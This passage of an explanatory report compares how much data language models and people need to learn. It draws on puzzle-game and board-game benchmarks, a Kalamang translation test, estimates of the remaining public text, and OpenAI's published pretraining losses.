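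The experiment may also underestimate the value of frontier training methods. Many were designed to keep very large models stable during training or to make them run faster, which hardly matters for the small models that Patel and Han could afford. But selecting text carefully probably helps small models most, because they have less room for useless material. Another estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues, puts the combined gain in computing efficiency at a factor of 3 a year, but with a range from 1.5 to 64.

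## Do trained models still need more examples than people to learn something new?

Trained models often don't need more examples than people when they learn from what is in the prompt. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in about half as many moves as the typical person who solved them. But after a session ends, a model keeps nothing from the prompt except what it wrote down, and making a new skill permanent still seems to take many more examples than a person needs.

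Comparing an adult with a trained model may be fairer than comparing a child with an untrained one. The adult and the trained model have both finished a long first stage of learning, so we can compare only how much new experience each needs to learn the same new task. Their earlier learning still differs, since the model has read far more than any person, while the adult has spent 20 years seeing, moving and dealing with other people.

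### From the prompt or by further training

A trained model can learn something new from its prompt (in-context learning) or through further training. Only further training changes the model's parameters, which lets it keep the new skill in every later session.

The Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues that further training is still extremely inefficient. It estimates that developers need at least hundreds of human experts for each skill, even one as narrow as turning old files into polished Word documents. The experts write sample answers and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. The essay points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

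Then comes reinforcement learning, with its hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, where a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. One reason for so many is the way a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), learns from them. It gives each attempt in a group a value that shows how its score compares with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. For a task that a model solves 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a success, while a group of 500 has a 99% chance.

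That is also why developers need the experts' examples, which get the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. A student who fails can read the worked solution or ask where the mistake was, but a model graded only pass or fail gets at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of words. Models may be able to learn more from each attempt. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a newer method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

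The essay's figures show how much data developers use, which may be more than a model needs. Hundreds of experts also cover more kinds of documents and clients than one employee ever would. The figures therefore make a large gap in sample efficiency plausible, but they don't measure it.

Critics reply that a trained model often picks up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or uses a new programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. On this view, the data-intensive stage of training builds general ability, and learning something new afterward takes few examples. *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts the essay's ratio but objects that "it's measuring the wrong loop".

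The two sides mostly describe different ways of learning, so both could be right. But a new notation usually resembles older ones that the model has already seen. A better test gives people and models the same unfamiliar task and equal experience with it.

### Puzzle games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed for this purpose. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at least six levels. Players get no instructions and have to work out even the goal themselves. The games leave out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, so that players need only basic ideas about objects, space, physics and goals. The foundation also checked that a million random moves would not solve any level after the first.

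The score depends on how many moves a player makes. This is a reasonable measure of experience because each move shows the player a little more of how the game works, so a player who needs fewer moves has learned from less experience.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who got one attempt at each game they played (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). It says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 games with public results, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among only the people who completed it.

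| Model | Tested in 2026 | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | March | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.37 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with only its own notes | September | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with its earlier reasoning kept | September | 99.9 |

The March scores make the models look worse than they were because, as The Decoder points out, the scoring squares a model's efficiency relative to people. A model that took ten times as many moves as the human baseline to finish a level would score 1% on that level.

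Astra's results don't depend on how the scoring works. When it could keep its earlier reasoning, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected that models might learn to solve the games but would still need much more exploration than people.

The count doesn't include thinking, and Astra did a lot of it. The run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000. As with NanoGPT Slowrun, extra computing may make up for less experience.

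Astra may also have practised on similar games during training. The foundation believes recent models had practised on material similar to its two earlier tests, partly because a Gemini model used the correct number code for the puzzles' colours without being told it. If Astra practised this way, some of its speed came from that. But many of the human players had presumably played video games before too.

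### Ten rounds of a board game

Most of the puzzle games take a person only a few minutes, while Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model improves over a much longer period of practice. The model plays the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game, ten times. Each playthrough has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model can use the first eight playthroughs to learn, and only the better of the last two counts.

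Epoch AI at first found that practice did not improve models' scores at a board game, even over 30 playthroughs (*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, July 2026). The models tried few of the possible card combinations and kept making the same tactical mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost an average of 2.1 cards per round to "fatigue", the game's version of damage, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. Detailed advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were not the models' only problem.

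Epoch then recruited 15 people to play under nearly the same conditions, and 13 stayed in the study. The best player reached all 21 objectives, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Epoch paid a bonus for reaching 10, which at the time counted as "better than AI".

That standard was soon out of date. Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card (Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*). Epoch banned the card, which the best human player had also used, because it let players avoid much of what the test was meant to measure. Since Astra's release, frontier models have scored above the human median on average and occasionally matched the best person.

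A model could still score highly by playing well from the start, so Epoch also compares runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two. In July, the models gained nothing from the extra practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from it in one setting, and several other models gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have more recently improved almost as much as people do.

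Human improvement is harder to measure because each person can play a game for the first time only once. Epoch compares each person's last two playthroughs with their first two. People knew the first two wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate their improvement. On the other hand, some already knew the game and had less to learn.

### A language from one book

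Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language*, Tanzer and colleagues put parts of a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences into models' prompts, then asked for new translations. One person learned the language from the same materials. The scores measure how closely a translation's letters match those of a correct one, and a perfect match scores 100.

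| Direction | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a whole Kalamang grammar book in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same book. Later models are harder to test fairly, since the book is public and they may have trained on it.

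The comparison is also weaker than it sounds because it involves a single human learner and only 50 short test sentences in each direction. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* found that nearly all the models' improvement came from the book's translated examples and almost none from its explanations of grammar. A person who reads that the verb comes last can apply the rule immediately, but these models seem to have learned mainly by matching examples.

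The same paper gives some evidence that further training doesn't always need vastly more data. An ordinary translation program trained on the book's examples did about as well as a language model with the whole book in its prompt.

### Keeping what was learned

A person who learns a board game on Saturday still knows most of it the following weekend. A model loses what it learned in context when the context ends, and the next session starts with the same parameters as before. The model can write notes for later sessions, but it has to reread them each time.

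A model's context also holds far less language than a person encounters in a lifetime. Many frontier models can take in about a million tokens, or 770,000 words. A typical adult hears and reads about 56,000 words a day, so a context of that size holds roughly two weeks of language. Before a long task fills the context, the program that runs the model replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction.

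A model can lose much of what it has learned if it keeps a poor record. With the same amount of reasoning per move, Astra scored 55% on the puzzle games when it had only its own notes and 99.9% when it also kept its earlier reasoning. Auditors who reviewed the board-game test in July found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of strategy.

In 2026, models got better at this kind of record-keeping. Epoch reports that newer models take better notes and gain more from practice. OpenAI has also given Astra an experimental feature that finds details in earlier messages and results even if the notes left them out. These changes help a model continue a long task, but they don't change its parameters.

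In continual learning, a model would update its parameters as it works. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network learned earlier. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" and has founded a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed to build systems that keep learning from their own experience (Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). That is still a goal, so for now a developer who wants a model to keep a new skill has to train it again or rely on notes.

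### Does the pretraining ratio predict any of this?

The exposure ratio is almost no use for predicting how much experience a trained model needs to learn a new task from a prompt. If a model with a ratio of about 76,000 needed that many times more experience than a person, a puzzle level that takes a person 30 moves would take the model 2.3 million, whereas Astra would actually need about 15.

The change in scores over time supports the same conclusion. Between March and September 2026, the best score on the puzzle games rose from under 1% to almost 100%. There is no sign that OpenAI achieved this by training Astra on less text than GPT-5.4, so the exposure ratio probably stayed the same or grew while the gap between models and people on these games disappeared.

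Training a model on more text relative to what a person encounters may even narrow the gap on new tasks. In-context learning first appears only after billions of tokens of training, and a model that has seen more kinds of problems is more likely to have learned something that helps with a new one. If so, much of pretraining goes toward building the ability to learn quickly later.

The ratio might be more relevant to further training, where models still seem to need far more examples and attempts than people. But even a thousand model attempts for each student attempt is far below 76,000, and neither figure measures how many attempts the model needed. To find out, researchers would have to teach a person and a trained model the same new skill from the same examples, updating the model's parameters along the way, and count how many examples each needed to reach the same level. They would then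 have to retest both a month later, without notes.

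## Does the gap mean that a shortage of text need not stop progress?

A shortage of text probably won't stop AI progress, but the gap between people and models is only part of the reason. People show that it's possible to learn from far less text, but this doesn't mean that anyone knows how to build a model that can do so or could afford to run it. OpenAI's models are more direct evidence, because they improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while their pretraining loss hardly changed.

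### How many years of text are left?

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The estimate already allows for training on the same text several times, so the gain from repetition can't be added again.

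The largest disclosed training total, Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens, is 13% of that stock. Disclosed totals grew about 2.7-fold a year between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1. If that pace had continued from Llama 4 Scout in 2025, the largest training run would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2027. But no total disclosed in 2026 exceeds 33 trillion. If totals double each year from there, they reach 300 trillion in 2029. (Doubling is what to expect if computing for pretraining grows fourfold a year and developers divide the growth equally between larger models and more text.)

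Developers run short of the best text first. Microsoft trained on its mathematics text more than five times on average while leaving most of its multilingual text unused. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that limits on the amount and quality of text are already reducing what developers gain from larger pretraining runs.

A gain in sample efficiency makes the stock last longer. If models need a tenth as much text to reach the same performance, 300 trillion tokens go as far as 3,000 trillion would have. But the need for text grows by a constant factor each year, so the time this adds is only

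$$\text{years added} = \frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

where $G$ is the gain in sample efficiency and $g$ is the yearly growth in text.

| Gain in sample efficiency | Years added if text doubles each year | Years added if text grows 2.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 12.9 times (NanoGPT Slowrun's best result) | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 76,000 times (the exposure ratio for a typical 20-year-old) | 16.2 | 11.3 |

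Even a thousandfold cut in the text a model needs would add only seven to ten years of growth at the usual pace. Training methods were already improving while that pace was set, so only improvements beyond the usual rate would add time. To end the shortage for good, developers would have to cut the text needed by an extra factor of two to three every year. Over six years, improvements in public training methods cut it by a factor of only about 1.1 a year.

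Running out of text may also matter less than it seems. Under the Chinchilla formula, going from 30 trillion training tokens to 300 trillion would lower a model's loss by only 0.01 to 0.03, depending on which set of constants we use, or less than 2% of the total loss. This is a long extrapolation from DeepMind's experiments, and small differences in loss can matter. Still, it suggests that the next 270 trillion tokens of ordinary text would improve a model much less than the first 30 trillion.

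### What people prove

A typical 20-year-old has heard and read roughly 304 million words and can learn most jobs. The brain is a physical system, so at least one physical system can become that capable with that much language. If a machine can't do the same, the obstacle therefore can't be a lack of text. It must be how the machine learns, or what it has besides text.

This argument doesn't depend on the exact size of the gap, and it holds even if no single person knows as much as a frontier model. Suppose a learner as efficient as a person had to start again for each of 10,000 occupations, with 304 million new words each time. It would need about 3 trillion words, or about 4 trillion tokens, which is little more than 1% of Epoch's estimated stock.

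However, the argument doesn't show how soon developers could match human efficiency. People watched birds fly for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. If people owe part of their efficiency to evolution, conversation or handling things, developers would also have to find substitutes for those. The argument doesn't show that the machine would be affordable either. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how much computing it would take to do the same work on chips.

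### Would a better method be cheap?

Byrnes believes that the brain uses a much better learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, and that it would need very little computing. The guess is that one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, could run a human-level AI at human speed and could also train it from scratch. If such a chip performs $10^{14}$ operations a second and training takes as long as growing up, the total is

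$$10^{14} \times 20 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 6 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

or about a six-hundredth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

The LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues nearly the opposite. Its author thinks that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that known techniques that use more computing for each example can close most of the rest. The author also thinks training a human-level AI would take at least a thousand times as much computing as the best gaming GPU can supply.

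The post's best evidence comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict the results of its actions, then tries out many actions within those predictions. EfficientZero V2 (2024) learned 26 Atari video games from about two hours of real play each. Its median score was 1.29 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the real game. It did much better than earlier programs that had used a hundred times as much data.

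These programs need less real experience because they use extra computation to practice in imagination. They also work in small, closed worlds, and not in all of them. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games. In *Private Eye*, a detective game that rarely gives points, it scored 100 and the human player scored about 70,000.

Byrnes argues that comparisons of machines with brains should count imagined practice. The program AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. People can't imagine nearly that many games, partly because they stop paying attention to the world while imagining them. This is a good reason to include imagined practice in the comparison. But Byrnes accepts that such techniques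 help a developer who has plenty of computing power and too little data, as would happen in a text shortage.

The two also disagree about whether known methods are nearly good enough. The post's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few familiar additions, could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person. Byrnes thinks no existing general algorithm could learn as a teenager does. Neither can point to an experiment that settles the question. Byrnes's low estimate of the computing required rests mainly on views about what the brain computes, so the gap in sample efficiency is weak evidence for it.

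Yarrow Bouchard, whose argument the post summarizes, takes the gap as a sign that human-level AI is far off, because nobody knows how to close it. Byrnes replied that this is compatible with believing that a much better algorithm exists. They agree that something fundamental is missing but disagree about what that means for timelines and risk. Nobody can tell from the gap when someone will find the missing piece. One commenter on the post pointed out that the discovery could come at any time and spread quickly, as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers spread to every frontier model during 2025.

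### One training run, billions of uses

Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, thinks that the gap is real but that companies can make money without closing it. If a person had to read every public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub to become a competent programmer, nobody would pay for the education. A company can pay for the equivalent because copies of one trained model do the work of many programmers:

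$$\text{cost per session} = \frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{number of sessions}} + \text{cost of running the model}$$

Suppose poor sample efficiency adds $5 billion to the cost of training a model, and the model handles 10 billion sessions before it is replaced. The inefficiency then adds 50 cents to the cost of each session.

Patel's argument addresses the cost of data, but a company can't buy more web text than exists. The argument works better for data that people can produce to order, such as experts' worked examples, and for the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. It is also weaker for rare skills. If the examples for a skill cost a million dollars and customers need it only a thousand times, the examples cost a thousand dollars per use. Patel accepts that many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data, and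 would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

### Could automated research find the method?

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Forethought, a research organization, argues that this could work. It expects that once AI systems match human researchers, software could improve faster and faster even without more chips, and that one result would be a learner at least as efficient as a person.

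This research wouldn't need a growing supply of text, because researchers can use the same text in every experiment. A method found this way would probably also work on other kinds of data. AlphaZero used the same learning method to master chess and Go, even though a network trained to play chess can't play Go. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it now also handles sound and images.

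Forethought expects two things to slow this down. First, models know today's methods well partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them, and no such material would exist for a technique that an AI had just invented. Second, developers can fairly easily improve training data up to the level of the best human experts by hiring them, but beyond that level an AI would have to create better examples itself. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the time needed.

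The first step looks weakest. Companies have to automate AI research before automated researchers can solve the text shortage, and Forethought accepts that a lack of suitable data might significantly delay that automation. There is plenty of code to train on, but there are few records of how good researchers choose what to try next.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that better sample efficiency often wouldn't help at all, because the relevant data doesn't exist for most valuable tasks. Text on the web usually describes a task without recording how someone did it, so learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself.

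The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Reed expects that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would get better at the company's tests without getting much better at anything outside. It also couldn't simulate everything it needed, because some information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until people choose.

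Forethought and Reed agree that an AI needs real-world experience to learn jobs, but disagree about how quickly companies could collect it. Forethought suggests having a thousand people in each occupation record their screens and wear head cameras, which would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. Reed expects the collection to be slow and expensive, with companies working through one customer after another. Forethought concedes that many organizations would refuse to share their records, but expects most of them to agree if offered high payments and exclusive contracts.

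In May 2026, Reed used board games as one example of how models can write good advice without being able to win. The example was out of date by autumn, when frontier models were beating the median human player at *Earthborne Rangers*, partly by learning from practice. But unlike board games, negotiations and elections don't offer unlimited practice.

### OpenAI's falling loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss measures how well each model predicts the same sample of the company's own code. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

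To get this loss, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token and averages the results, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A loss of 0.91 therefore means that the model gave the correct token a probability of $e^{-0.91}$, or 40%, on average (using the geometric mean). The losses below are quoted in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

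| Model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

The best evidence that progress doesn't depend on ever more text is that models kept improving in years when their loss barely changed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, but was far more capable. OpenAI must have made most of that progress after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

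The reason the loss then fell so quickly is less clear. OpenAI could have trained larger models, used more text, chosen training text more like the test text, or found methods that learn more from each token. The published losses don't distinguish between these causes, because they come without the numbers of tokens and parameters or the amount of computing used. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the amount of computing used.

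OpenAI's loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the mathematics model, and more text of the same kind is probably not the main cause. By the Chinchilla formula, unlimited extra text would lower the loss of a model already trained on 30 trillion tokens by only 0.02 to 0.07. The comparison is rough, because the formula describes general text and OpenAI tested its models on code. A larger share of code in the training data could have lowered their loss on code without making the models better learners.

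In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests an ordinary explanation for the fast fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problems, applied the research it had accumulated in that time to a model released around March 2026, and began using computing power it previously couldn't use. If so, OpenAI was partly catching up, and the fast fall may not last.

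Some of it may also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend is an artifact. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. Kaplan (2026) showed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's loss has also been falling over time, so at least the general direction doesn't depend on OpenAI's test.

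These losses therefore show that a shortage of text had not stopped pretraining from improving by late 2026, but they don't show that models had started to learn from less text. Estimates of software progress have the same limitation. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates that software progress cuts the computing needed by a factor of about three or four each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that such figures include gains from better data as well as better algorithms. A developer who picks the best pages from a larger crawl of the web saves computing but uses up the stock of text faster.

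Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more to progress in pretraining than better training methods. They warn that developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so much by selecting from it, and that the main source of progress would stall if synthetic data can't add to that stock effectively. They have no particular reason to expect synthetic data to fail in this way, but they did not test it.

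Pachocki thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in an "avalanche" as soon as 2027, with AI helping to make them. If so, some might reduce the need for text, while others might lower a model's loss in other ways. Smaller companies such as Q Labs and Oak Lab are working directly on how models learn.

### Languages that have already run out

Most languages reached the limit of available text long ago. For each of 21 of the 45 languages in their collection, Jumelet and colleagues had text equivalent to only a million English words, about what a child in an average American home hears in two months.

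Sample efficiency is worth more here than it is in English. For a frontier developer, a 12.9-fold saving postpones a shortage by three or four years. For a language with a million words of text, it would make them worth nearly 13 million, or about two years of a child's listening. Models learn most common English grammar from about 10 million words, so that could be the difference between a model that speaks the language and one that doesn't. (Q Labs measured the saving on 100 million tokens of English, and it may be smaller for a corpus a hundredth of that size.)

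These languages lack written text, but their speakers still produce a lot of speech. Two hundred people who each spoke 12,792 words a day, the average in Tidwell and colleagues' recordings, would say about 930 million words a year. That is more than nine times the BabyLM limit, from a community about as large as that of Kalamang speakers. Very little of this speech becomes available for a model to learn from, but children in such communities become fluent from what they hear, without reading the language.

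Recording more of that speech may help sooner than a new learning method. Microphones running all day for three years in a willing family's home could capture around 20 million words, if the family talked as much as an average American one. Someone would then have to transcribe the recordings, or developers would need models that learn well from sound. Developers can also start from a model already trained on larger languages. This reduces the amount of text needed in the new language but relies on trillions of tokens in the larger ones.
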